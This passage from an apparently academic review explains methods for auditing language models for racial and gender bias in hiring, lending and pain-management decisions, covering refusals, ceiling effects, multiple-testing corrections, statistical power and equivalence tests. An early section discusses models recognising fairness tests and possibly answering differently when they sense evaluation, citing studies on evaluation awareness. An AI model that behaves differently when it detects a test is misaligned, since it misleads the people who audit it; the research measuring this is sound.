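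Lukk offers three explanations for equal splitting in transparent prompts. The models may recognise an audit and give the socially desirable answer. They may respond to the prompt's resemblance to bias tests in their training data without inferring its purpose. Or they may split equally because the claims are equal.

To measure recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran started a new conversation with each model, showed it a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. In one version, the model chose from five options, including routine processing of applications and a test of fairness or demographic bias. In the other, it answered in its own words. The table shows how often the models identified the request as a fairness or bias test.

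| Content of the original request | Chosen from a list | In the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| One application under names of four races | 100% | 89% |
| One application with four hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names of four races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 74% | 5% |
| A single application | 50% | 0% |

Listing "fairness test" as an option evidently leads models to choose it. They chose it for 74% of the requests in which every name came from the same group, although these requests contained no demographic comparison to detect. For single applications, the rate ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet no model mentioned a bias test when it answered freely.

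The open question has weaknesses too. A model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and the researchers scored the answers with a keyword search they had not validated separately. They therefore treat the two rates as lower and upper limits. Both questions also came after the decision, so the answers show whether a model can identify a test when asked about a prompt's purpose, not whether it considered that purpose while ranking the candidates.

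These results also cannot show that recognition causes ties. The models recognised every kind of prompt in which they tied, but those prompts always contained identical applications, which is reason enough to tie. A researcher could separate the two explanations by using equally qualified candidates with differently worded résumés, as Castleman and colleagues did, and asking an open question about the purpose of each prompt. If models tied more often when they recognised a test, with the similarity of the résumés held constant, recognition would be the more likely cause.

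The hiring results provide some evidence against a hidden penalty for Black applicants. If models suppressed such a penalty only when they noticed a test, it should have appeared in the disguised rankings, which they almost never described, in their own words, as tests. Vohra and Ravikiran found no gap larger than 0.052 places in those rankings. For single applications, which no model described as a bias test, the models rated Black names slightly higher.

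Research on tests in general also finds that recognition depends on how researchers measure it. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Most did better than chance, but several strong performers dropped to about chance when test questions lost their distinctive format. Different measures of awareness were mostly unrelated to one another.

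Looking inside a model doesn't avoid this problem. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect tests from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. It appeared to work, but it flagged 94.5% of ordinary user requests once she rewrote them in a test format, such as multiple choice. When she trained it on examples whose format didn't reveal whether they were tests, the false alarms fell to 7.2%. The original classifier had mostly detected format, although the model's internal activity did contain information about purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that what six open models represent internally about being tested can differ from what they write about it.

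A model may respond to a group in the same way even when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Sociologists often describe fictional people with many traits, partly to hide which trait the study is about so that respondents answer more candidly. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave four such surveys to eleven models and to about 500 people per survey. In one, German respondents rated how close a relationship they could accept with a person, from not wanting them in the country to welcoming them into the family. They gave lower ratings to Muslims and to people from mainly Muslim countries. Some models did the opposite, rating Syrians above Poles and Ukrainians.

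Models trained to follow instructions tended to favour marginalised groups in these surveys, although they still showed stereotypes in less explicit tests. Weeber and colleagues suggest that mentioning a group is enough to trigger the socially desirable answers that models learn in training. Their surveys stated traits such as religion and nationality outright, so a name may not have the same effect. But if their explanation is right, a model can answer differently without recognising that it is being tested. Gao and Kreiss likewise use "testing mode" to mean only a change in behaviour that test-like prompts produce, and do not claim that the model enters a distinct internal state.

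## Refusals, unreadable answers and insensitive measures

Some prompts produce no usable answer. The model may decline to judge the applicant, reach its output limit before giving a verdict, or reply in a format that the researcher's program can't read. Researchers often exclude these answers, which can create a gap between groups that doesn't exist in the model's decisions.

### How missing answers create a gap

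Suppose a model considers 1,000 loan files under White names and the same files under Black names. It approves 600 in each group. It would deny the other 400 in each group if it always answered, but it refuses to answer for 40 of them under White names and 200 under Black names.

| | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 600 |
| Denied | 360 | 200 |
| Refused | 40 | 200 |
| Approval rate among answered files | 62.5% | 75% |
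| Approval rate if refusals count as denials | 60% | 60% |

Among the answered files, the model seems to favour Black applicants by 12.5 percentage points, but only because refusals removed more denials from their total. A false gap like this arises only if refusals depend on both the name and the answer the model would have given. If the model had refused 200 files with Black names at random, the approval rate among the rest would still be about 60%.

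Researchers distort the estimated effect of a treatment when they drop observations because of something the treatment may have influenced. Experimenters call this post-treatment bias, and Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres warn about it in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment and What to Do about It* (2018). *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2019) applies the point to audits of people, where researchers can compare the quality of replies to two groups only among people who replied, and the name may have affected who did.

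Counting refusals as denials gives the right answer here because every refused file would otherwise have been denied, but a researcher wouldn't normally know that. How to count refusals should depend on what happens to real applicants. If a lender's software discards unanswered applications, a refusal amounts to a denial, but if the software passes them to a loan officer, the refusal may only cause a delay. In both cases, the difference between refusal rates of 4% and 20% is itself a finding.

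A researcher who doesn't want to guess the missing answers can calculate the most extreme gaps possible. The approval rate for White names is 60% if the model would have approved none of the refused files, and 64% if it would have approved all of them. For Black names, the limits are 60% and 80%. The Black rate minus the White rate therefore lies between −4 and +20 points. This range is 24 points wide, which is the sum of the two refusal rates, and sampling error widens it further.

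Because a name study uses the same cases for both groups, the researcher can also drop any case where either answer is missing. In the example, this removes the false gap as long as the model approves the same 600 files under both names. But dropping cases can also hide real bias. If there were 50 files that the model would approve under a White name and deny under a Black one, the model might refuse to answer for exactly those files. Dropping them would then remove every instance of unequal treatment.

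### How often answers are missing

In their Japanese hiring study, Hoffstedde and colleagues tested whether hiding names would remove the models' preference for women. GPT-4o refused 42% of requests when a filter replaced each name with a placeholder, and they excluded it from this test but kept it in the main comparison, where names were visible. The refusals couldn't have created a gender gap, because the male and female versions of a prompt were identical without names. But the finding about hiding names covers only the other four models and leaves out the one that had shown the strongest preference for women.

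*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports readable answers to 97.8% of prompts in a test of names on 19 models. Sixteen models answered at least 98.5% of the time, so if all received the same number of prompts, the other three together left roughly 6 to 14% of theirs unanswered. The researchers dropped the missing answers, arguing that this introduces no bias unless refusals are related to the outcome. They also report that Gemini models refused some tasks about negative attributes, so refusals did depend on the question. Even a low rate of missing answers matters when the gap between groups is small. With 2.2% of answers missing in each group, the range of possible gaps is 4.4 points wide, about twice the gap that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5.

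Asking models about race directly gives clearer evidence that refusals vary with the name. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) had models classify North Carolina voters by race from their names and compared the results with the voters' self-reported race. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no usable label for 75.0% of Black voters, 67.5% of White voters, 29.4% of Asian voters and 18.2% of Hispanic voters.

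These missing labels distorted an age comparison. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but the difference was 10.3 years when calculated from Haiku's labels. Haiku often answered "unknown" for older Black voters, so the Black voters it labeled were unusually young. Missing labels accounted for 4.4 of the 6 extra years and wrong labels for the rest.

A request to guess someone's race probably provokes more refusals than a question about a loan. In a study by Pipal and colleagues, Haiku guessed the race of only 53.8% of voters, and was right about 89.3% of those. When the researchers added the voter's county, which made the request look more like a query about a real person, Haiku guessed for only 31.1%. Researchers who check their names by asking a model to guess the race should therefore report how often it declined.

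Refusals can also depend on the cue. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia on sensitive topics such as race and religion. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, but almost never when the request was in African American Vernacular English. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that refusals of requests for harmful text also varied by group, and that among religions the rates were highest for Jews and Muslims. Neither study tested decisions about named applicants.

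### Testing whether failures depend on the name

For *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews tested whether unusable answers depended on the patient's race and sex. Only 70 of 58,080 answers in their second study were invalid. All came from models that reason before answering, and most of these had used up their token allowance on the reasoning. Each case appeared under eight identities with the same seed or run number, and these eight answers formed a block. The test works like this:

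1. Mark each answer as valid or failed.
2. Count the failures for each identity and calculate how uneven the counts are.
3. Shuffle the marks at random among the eight identities within each block, and calculate the unevenness again.
4. Repeat step 3 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that are at least as uneven as the real data.

Because the shuffling stays within blocks, a difficult case that fails for every identity can't look like an effect of identity. The largest set of failures was 26, from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash when the prompt stated race and sex. Seven concerned Black women and one concerned a Black man, but the p-value was 0.28, so chance could easily produce such a spread.

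Young and Matthews note that with so few failures, the test could have detected only a large imbalance. Missing answers were much more common for this model than the overall total suggests: 7 of 150 for Black women and 4 of 150 for White men. Depending on what those answers would have been, the gap between the two groups in a yes-or-no decision could fall anywhere in a range about 7 points wide.

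If each case has only two names, a researcher can apply McNemar's test to refusals instead of verdicts. If no loan file in the earlier example was refused under both names, the files refused under just one name split 200 to 40. The test statistic is 160² ÷ 240, or about 107, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

### Measures that cannot move

Even with a complete set of answers, a study can miss a name's influence if the model approves or rejects nearly every case. Suppose a name multiplies the odds of approval by 1.5. This raises an approval rate of 50% to 60%, but a rate of 99% only to 99.3%. At the higher rate, an equivalence test could lead researchers to conclude that the name has almost no effect, although the same influence would matter in closer cases.

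This ceiling affected part of the pain study. In 50 cases written by a clinician, nine of the 17 model configurations offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time. The clinician considered an opioid appropriate in all 50, so these cases also couldn't show whether a model withholds opioids correctly. A researcher can avoid a ceiling by testing cases beforehand and including some on which the model's answers vary.

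Scores can be just as rigid. Llama 3.2 3B gave each of the six cases in the first study the same pain rating every time, whatever the patient's name or the random seed, so each of the sixteen names averaged 7.33. The names didn't affect these ratings, but that is little evidence of how the model would treat patients in less clear-cut cases.

A model may also copy its answer from the case. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, such as "Rates pain 9/10". Two of the four models returned that number every time, and the others did so in 83.3% and 60.8% of answers. A copied number can't differ between groups, so the researchers replaced the ratings with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room. The same problem could affect a loan file that already contains a risk score.

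### The "Illusion of Neutrality" audit

A model can also look fair because it is bad at the task. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality". He asked 13 versions of commercial chatbots to rate three résumés from 1 to 100, each under 18 names and with the name removed. Grok 3's average ratings for the finance and human-resources résumés were the same for every combination of race and gender as for the nameless version.

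Webster then submitted the nameless résumés for the wrong jobs. For an HR manager's job, ChatGPT running GPT-4o gave the HR résumé 83, a fraud-team manager's résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24. Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89. He also tested a service worker's résumé filled with irrelevant financial jargon, including a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. Grok gave it 92 for a finance director's job, while GPT-4o gave it a very low score.

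The audit shows that Grok 3 judged these résumés poorly, but it doesn't show that poor judgment is why names had so little effect. GPT-4o was the best of the 13 models at distinguishing suitable from unsuitable candidates, yet its average ratings for the finance and HR résumés also changed by no more than 1.6 points for any group. However, Grok rated the third résumé 0.6 to 4.8 points lower with a name than without one. The audit used only one résumé per job, so these patterns may not hold more widely.

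An audit that finds no gap should include a positive control, a change that ought to affect the answer. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) used one to confirm that models registered real differences in quality before interpreting very small effects of race and gender. The control should be about as subtle as the bias the audit is meant to detect, because a model that can tell a waiter from a finance director may still miss a small difference in experience. Castleman and colleagues used a more demanding test, adding a single qualification to one of two equal résumés.

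### What each kind of answer can detect

| Type of answer | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | A change in the decision | Misses shifts that don't cross the model's threshold |
| Score | Shifts too small to change a decision | The model may use only a few values or copy one from the case |
| Token probability | Very small shifts, without sampling noise | The shift may never change a decision, and some services don't report probabilities |
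| Free text | Differences in tone, emphasis and omitted facts | The tool that scores the text adds its own errors |

A study usually needs fewer answers to detect a name's effect on scores than on yes-or-no decisions. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a name adds 1 point. If the model approves everyone above the average, a study of its decisions needs about 1.6 times as many independent answers as a study of its scores. If it approves about 98% of applicants, the study of decisions needs nearly eight times as many. These figures assume that the model uses the whole scale. In the first pain study, the models used only two to four different ratings, which reduces the advantage of using scores.

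Using token probabilities doesn't avoid the problem of refusals. Researchers often divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which ignores the chance that the model will begin a refusal instead. Suppose a model's probabilities are 0.60 for yes, 0.36 for no and 0.04 for a refusal under one name, and 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 under another. The calculation gives 62.5% and 75%, the same false gap as in the loan example. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability also depends on the reasoning it happened to write.

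Free text can reveal differences that a verdict hides, such as the changes in emphasis that *Bias in the Tails* found in summaries of identical résumés. Young and Matthews acknowledge that the short, structured answers in their study may have suppressed a bias that free text would show.

However, the usual tools for scoring free text handle refusals badly. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) tested seven tools on answers that included refusals. One word list scored refusals as free of bias, so including them made the disparity between nationalities look smaller. Another, HurtLex, appeared to detect that models refused some groups more often, but only because it lists the word "can" and matched it in "I can't". The four tools that used a language model as the judge either flagged most answers or rated refusals as unbiased. No tool identified the disparity in refusals,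 so researchers need to count refusals separately for each group.

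## Testing many groups, tasks and models

An audit that compares seven groups with White men on three tasks, with five models and two prompt wordings, makes 7 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 210 comparisons. By chance alone, about ten or eleven of them would be significant at the 0.05 level.

If names make no difference, a single test avoids a false positive with probability 0.95. For *m* independent tests,

*chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95ᵐ*

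Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 contrasts, which gives an 84% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* includes 1,386 tests, so at least one false positive is practically certain. The expected number is about 69, even if the tests are correlated.

### Three corrections

Suppose a researcher compares seven groups with White men in one model and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The three most common corrections compare them with different thresholds:

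| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0071 | 0.0083 | 0.0143 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.0071 | 0.0100 | 0.0214 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 0.0286 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.0071 | 0.0167 | 0.0357 |
| 6 | 0.300 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 | 0.0429 |
| 7 | 0.650 | 0.0071 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, five of the seven results are significant. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and applies the resulting threshold, 0.0071, to all of them. Only the first result has a p-value below that threshold.

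The Holm correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, then 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Here the second p-value, 0.008, just passes and the third, 0.022, fails, so two results are significant.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, sets each one's threshold at its rank times 0.05/7, and checks them starting with the largest. The three largest p-values fail, but the next, 0.027, is below its threshold of 0.0286. It and the three smaller ones therefore count as significant, including 0.022, which is slightly above its own threshold.

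Bonferroni and Holm both limit the chance of even one false positive in the whole set to 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, proved that his method never finds fewer effects than Bonferroni. In his example of ten tests, with four very large effects and two moderate ones, Bonferroni detects both moderate effects 44% of the time and Holm's method does so 57% of the time. He recommends his method wherever researchers use Bonferroni for such tests.

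*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) instead introduced a method that keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results, at or below 5%. This is an average over many studies, so all four results in the example could still be false positives. The original proof covered independent tests. According to *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, the method is also valid for positively correlated p-values, and a stricter version handles other kinds of dependence.

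The choice of correction depends on how much damage one false positive would do. A researcher who accuses a model of discrimination because at least one of seven gaps is significant has no evidence if that gap is a fluke, so Holm is the better choice. Someone who screens hundreds of combinations for leads to test again can tolerate a few false leads. *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA* recommends controlling the false discovery rate for that kind of screening.

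### Which tests to correct together

A correction applies to a set of tests, called a family, and researchers define families differently. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), an audit of library chatbots, corrects for nine comparisons at a time, pairing each of three models with each of three statistical classifiers, within each setting and demographic characteristic. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) puts unrelated characteristics in separate families and separates yes-or-no measures from continuous ones. Vohra and Ravikiran used a single family for all groups, fields and answer formats.

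Whether a result is significant can depend on how many comparisons are corrected together as a family. When Young and Matthews applied Benjamini–Hochberg to all their comparisons at once, none was significant. When they applied Holm to seven groups at a time, six comparisons were significant, all in favour of Black patients. Holm is the stricter method, so the difference comes from the size of the family.

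The same is true of the small advantage for Black names in Vohra and Ravikiran's lending ratings. It had an uncorrected p-value of roughly 0.003 and was not significant after correction for all 36 contrasts. It would have been significant after a Bonferroni correction for only the four groups in the lending ratings, which sets the threshold at 0.0125.

The family of tests that researchers correct for should match their claim. A hospital that wants to know whether one model treats patients differently has no reason to correct for tests of sixteen others. But researchers who test seventeen models and report bias in one should correct for all seventeen tests, because each gave them a chance to find it. They should choose the family before they see the results, since either choice can seem reasonable afterwards.

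### Harm that a strict correction can hide

Suppose a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap with a single test. A Bonferroni correction lowers that chance to 54% with seven comparisons, 35% with 36, and 9% with 1,386. A small audit of many groups can therefore miss a serious disparity mainly because it included so many other comparisons.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate how the Bonferroni correction reduces statistical power with a trial of two heart-attack treatments that compared 15 outcomes. Fewer patients died on the newer treatment, with a p-value of 0.0095, the fourth-smallest of the 15. That result fails the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 but passes under their method, which sets a threshold of 0.0133 for the fourth-smallest p-value.

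A false alarm about a language model usually leads to another round of testing, but a missed disparity can affect every applicant the model judges. Researchers can reduce the risk of missing a disparity by naming a few primary comparisons, which need only a mild correction for multiple testing, and by reporting the effect size and confidence interval for all the others. A large gap that is not statistically significant after correction is a reason to collect more data, and it does not show that the model is fair.

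### Several groups compared with one reference

When an audit compares seven groups with White men, a chance error in the White men's average affects all seven comparisons. If that average happens to be too low, every other group seems to do better.

Suppose a study compares seven groups with the same reference group, and there are no true differences between any of them. If all eight averages are equally precise, any two of the seven differences have a correlation of 0.5. All seven differences point the same way whenever the reference group has the highest or lowest average, which has a probability of 2/8, or 25%. Seven independent differences would all point the same way only 1.6% of the time.

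In the part of the pain study that used names, two of the four models recommended strong opioids less often for all seven other groups than for White men. Young and Matthews do not treat these seven results as independent evidence of a preference for White men.

Dunnett's test is designed for comparing several groups with one reference. It accounts for the correlation between these comparisons, so it is slightly less strict than Bonferroni. In Holm's example with nine treatments, one control and four observations of each, the test statistic has to exceed 2.54 under Dunnett's test and 2.71 under Bonferroni. Researchers can also reduce the error that the comparisons share by using more names and cases for the reference group than for the others.

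Reporting the gap between the highest and lowest group can also exaggerate differences between groups. Even if group has no effect, the highest and lowest of six averages typically differ by 2.53 standard deviations, while two averages differ by only 1.13. An audit that compares the spread across six groups with the difference between two identical runs will therefore find about 2.25 times as much variation between groups as between runs, as Morla and colleagues proved. A fair baseline is the spread across six identical runs.

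### Choices made after seeing the answers

Correcting for every test a researcher ran is not enough if the data influenced which tests to run. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe researchers who run a single reasonable analysis but would have run a different, equally reasonable one if the data had looked different. Because these researchers ran only one analysis, they may sincerely believe they have no multiple-comparisons problem.

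Suppose a researcher expects a racial gap, notices that it is larger among women's names than men's, and tests only the women's gap for significance. If race has no effect, the larger of two independent gaps will still be significant 9.75% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

A name study involves many analytic choices. The researcher might drop a name that seems ambiguous, use White women as the reference group, analyse scores instead of decisions, exclude refusals or focus on engineering jobs. With two options for each, these five choices allow 32 analyses, and a researcher who expects bias in general could justify most of them.

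Gelman and Loken's examples come from psychology. One study reported that the relationship between men's arm circumference and their views on redistributing wealth depended on their social status. Among American participants, this result became significant only after the researchers dropped two survey questions that correlated poorly with the rest. Dropping them may have been sensible, but the decision depended on the data. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), Gelman argues that decisions about preparing data, such as which observations to exclude, create the same problem as decisions about analysing it.

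Choosing an analysis based on the data can raise the risk of a false positive even if the researcher hasn't seen the test result. Rubin gives the example of a researcher who plans to compare men's and women's self-esteem, finds that the scores are skewed and takes their logarithms before testing. This makes the scores more suitable for the test but still raises the risk.

The random draws in a permutation test can affect whether a result is significant. Between two interim runs of Young and Matthews' analysis, one corrected p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044 although its data had not changed. Their test reversed the signs of differences at random, and adding another model to the analysis changed the random draws. A less careful researcher could have reported the significant result and stopped there. Young and Matthews increased the number of random patterns from 10,000 to 200,000, gave each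 comparison its own seed and disclosed the change.

### What preregistration fixes

Researchers preregister a study by making a dated record of their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Readers can then check which tests were planned. Vohra and Ravikiran, for example, kept five later extensions separate from their planned contrasts. Young and Matthews did not preregister the pain study. They finalized its two hypotheses after they knew the results of the first experiment, so they describe their analyses as exploratory.

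A preregistered plan can still be vague. For example, "We will exclude invalid answers" doesn't specify whether a refusal counts as invalid. Preregistration also can't show that the names differ only in race, and it doesn't prevent mistakes such as the scheduling error in Vohra and Ravikiran's test of paraphrases.

Querying a language model costs so little that a researcher can run the whole audit privately, register a plan that fits the results, and run it again. The second run would probably agree with the first if it used the same names, cases and model, since it would repeat any quirks of those names and cases.

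The low cost also permits a remedy, which is to explore freely with half of the names and cases and then test the most interesting patterns on the other half. This uses more of the data than a single planned test would. Gelman also says that a single preregistered comparison is not his preferred solution.

### The 85% figure

One of the most widely quoted results about AI hiring, that language models favour White names 85.1% of the time, comes from Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They tested three embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers rather than writing answers. The similarity between a résumé's list and a job description's list measures how well the two match.

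The study used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. Each résumé appeared under 80 first names, twenty for each combination of race (Black or White) and gender, all with the surname Williams. For each job description, Wilson and Caliskan selected the 10% of résumés that matched best, then used a chi-square test to check whether Black and White names were equally common among those selected. They ran this test for each of three models in each of the nine occupations, for a total of 27 tests for race.

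White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%, and the rest showed no significant difference. The 85.1% is therefore a share of tests. It does not mean that White applicants were selected 85% of the time, and it says nothing about the size of their advantage. (The percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of tests, since 8.6% of 27 is 2.3, so they presumably come from a finer count.)

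In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, a summary of their study for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) write that Black men's names, compared with White men's, "were selected 0% of the time". The models did select Black men's names, but less often than White men's, which had a significant advantage in all 27 tests. The summary's wording encourages readers to think that Black men's names were never selected.

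The paper mentions no multiple-testing correction, but it has more serious weaknesses. If the tests were valid and race had no effect, we would expect only one or two of the 27 to be significant. But the tests are not independent, because they all use the same 80 names and the three models all descend from Mistral-7B, with one a further-trained version of another. The chi-square test also ignores differences between individual names.

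The choice of names changed the result. Wilson and Caliskan first chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the larger White population. When they repeated the tests with White names that were about as common as the Black ones, the pattern reversed, with Black names favored in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. They report this as evidence that the models are sensitive to how common a name is.

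The reversal doesn't prove that popularity explains everything, because the second list of White names includes Ethel, Mildred and Wilbert, which probably suggest older people. The Black men's names include Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad, so religion or foreign origin may have contributed to the low selection rates for Black men. The original list may better represent a real pool of applicants, but it can't separate race from popularity.

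The size of the gap received less attention. When a model called GritLM screened accountants and auditors, for example, White names had an advantage of about 10%. Wilson, Kang and colleagues later reanalysed the data in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), selecting the top 50 candidates in each screening and dividing the lower selection rate by the higher one. For Black and White men screened by GritLM, the ratio averaged 0.763, or roughly 22 places for one group and 28 for the other. It fell below 0.8, the usual American warning level, in 55.4% of screenings, and below 0.666, a stricter threshold based on statistical significance, in 20.7%.

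The ratio always divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, so it can't show which group was selected less often, and chance alone pushes it below 1. If an employer drew 50 people at random from a large pool with equal numbers of both groups, the ratio would average about 0.81 and fall below 0.8 in 48% of draws. Chance probably played a smaller role in the study, since the same résumés appeared under both sets of names, but the reanalysis doesn't estimate how much of the 55.4% is due to chance. The results also come from three embedding models from 2024, and none of the newer chat models that Gao and colleagues tested significantly favoured White names.

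## Small effects, statistical power and practical importance

A study that finds no significant gap between groups may simply have been too small to detect one. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a study has a stated chance, usually 80%, of finding significant. At the 0.05 level,

*minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × standard error*

An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all estimates would fall below that threshold by chance. For 80% of estimates to reach it, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 standard errors in total.

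Bertrand and Mullainathan found a callback gap of 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8. An experiment of that size can reliably detect gaps of about 2.2 points or more, but it would detect a true gap of 1 point only about a quarter of the time.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. When the true gap is half the minimum detectable effect, or 1.4 standard errors, only 29% of studies get a significant result. The estimates in those studies must be at least 1.96 standard errors, which is 1.4 times the true gap.

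### How many prompts a one-point gap requires

Suppose a model approves about half of all applications, and a researcher wants to detect a gap of 1 percentage point. If the two groups' names appear on different, randomly chosen applications, the standard error with *n* prompts per group is √(2 × 0.25/*n*). Setting 2.80 times this equal to 0.01 gives

*n = 2 × 0.25 × (2.80/0.01)² = 39,200 prompts per group*

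If every application appears under both names, only the pairs with different verdicts add noise. When a share *d* of pairs disagree and the gap is small, the standard error is about √(*d*/*n*). With 6% of pairs disagreeing,

*n = 0.06 × (2.80/0.01)² ≈ 4,700 pairs*

That is 9,400 prompts in total instead of 78,400. The 6% is realistic for a stable model, since GPT-3.5's verdicts differed in 5.8% of pairs in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues.

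| True gap | Independent prompts per group | Pairs, if 6% disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 156,800 | 18,800 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 4,700 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 1,200 |

How much pairing reduces the required sample size depends on how stable the model's answers are. If each answer were effectively a coin toss, half of all pairs would disagree and the researcher would need 39,200 pairs, so pairing would not reduce the sample size at all.

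These figures ignore variation between names. If names within a group typically differ by 1 point, 10 names per group give a minimum detectable effect of about 1.25 points, even with unlimited prompts. Detecting a 1-point gap would take at least 16 names per group. With 40 names per group, detecting that gap would take about 7,700 pairs instead of 4,700.

A very low minimum detectable effect can also mean that names were unlikely to change decisions in the cases tested. In the hiring part of their audit, Vohra and Ravikiran report a minimum detectable effect of 0.47 percentage points for yes-or-no decisions, although each racial group's names appeared in only 600 of them. The models shortlisted 56% of applications, and the gap between Black and White names was −0.2 points, or about one decision in 600. The standard error is tiny because names almost never changed a decision. But the audit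 used only twelve applications. If none was borderline, the decisions could hardly have changed, and the result is weak evidence about borderline applicants.

### Testing for a negligible difference

"Not significant" means that the data are compatible with no gap. They may be compatible with a large gap too. To show that a gap is small, researchers use an equivalence test:

1. Before seeing the data, choose a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter.
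2. Test whether the data rule out a gap at least that large in favour of the first group.
3. Do the same for the second group.
4. If both tests are significant at the 0.05 level, conclude that the gap lies within the margin.

This amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests is run at the 5% level. The table shows four invented studies with a margin of 1 point.

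| Estimated gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.7 | No | Yes |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | −3.1 to 3.5 | No | No |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.2 to 3.8 | Yes | No |

The first two studies have the same nonsignificant estimate, but only the first is evidence that the gap is small. The third found a real gap, but it was within the range the researcher had decided in advance was too small to matter.

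An exploratory rerun by Vohra and Ravikiran shows how easily a nonsignificant result can be mistaken for a disappearing effect. Two models gave Black names hiring ratings 0.075 higher than those for White names (95% interval 0.012 to 0.138). With reasoning switched on, the advantage was 0.009 (−0.071 to 0.088). The second interval still contains 0.075, so the advantage may not have changed at all, although the researchers write that reasoning weakens the effect.

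The conclusion depends on a well-chosen margin. The margins that Vohra and Ravikiran took from Lukk's aid benchmark suit a replication, but a gap smaller than the published one may still matter to an applicant.

### The pain-management audit

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* uses equivalence tests more than most audits do. Young and Matthews changed only each patient's race and sex, either stating them in a label such as "Black woman" or suggesting them with a name, and compared seven groups with White men.

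In the first study, four open models rated the pain in six cases and chose a type of painkiller. The second study, from November 2026, covered 24 configurations of 17 models. A configuration is a model with a particular setting, such as reasoning on or off. All 24 configurations answered the original six cases, and 17 of these configurations also answered 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public dataset written by a clinician. For each Q-Pain case, they decided whether to offer an opioid and whether the dose should be low or high.

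After correction for all 1,386 comparisons, none in the second study was significant. In the first study, the closest thing to a name effect came mostly from the name Greg Baker. The equivalence tests are more informative, and the table gives their results for the 238 comparisons of each outcome on the Q-Pain cases.

| Outcome | Margin | Comparisons within the margin, out of 238 |
|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 1 point | 238 |
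| Pain rating | 0.25 points | 237 |
| Opioid offered | 10 percentage points | 229 |
| Opioid offered | 5 percentage points | 170 |
| High dose | 10 percentage points | 222 |
| High dose | 5 percentage points | 118 |

The main margin for pain ratings was 1 point, half the change that matters clinically to patients with chronic pain. Young and Matthews rightly call this generous for a comparison between groups. In the first study, each model's ratings had a standard deviation of only about 1 point across all cases, so a model could underrate one group's pain considerably and still stay within the margin. The result at the 0.25-point margin is much stronger evidence that these models rated the groups alike.

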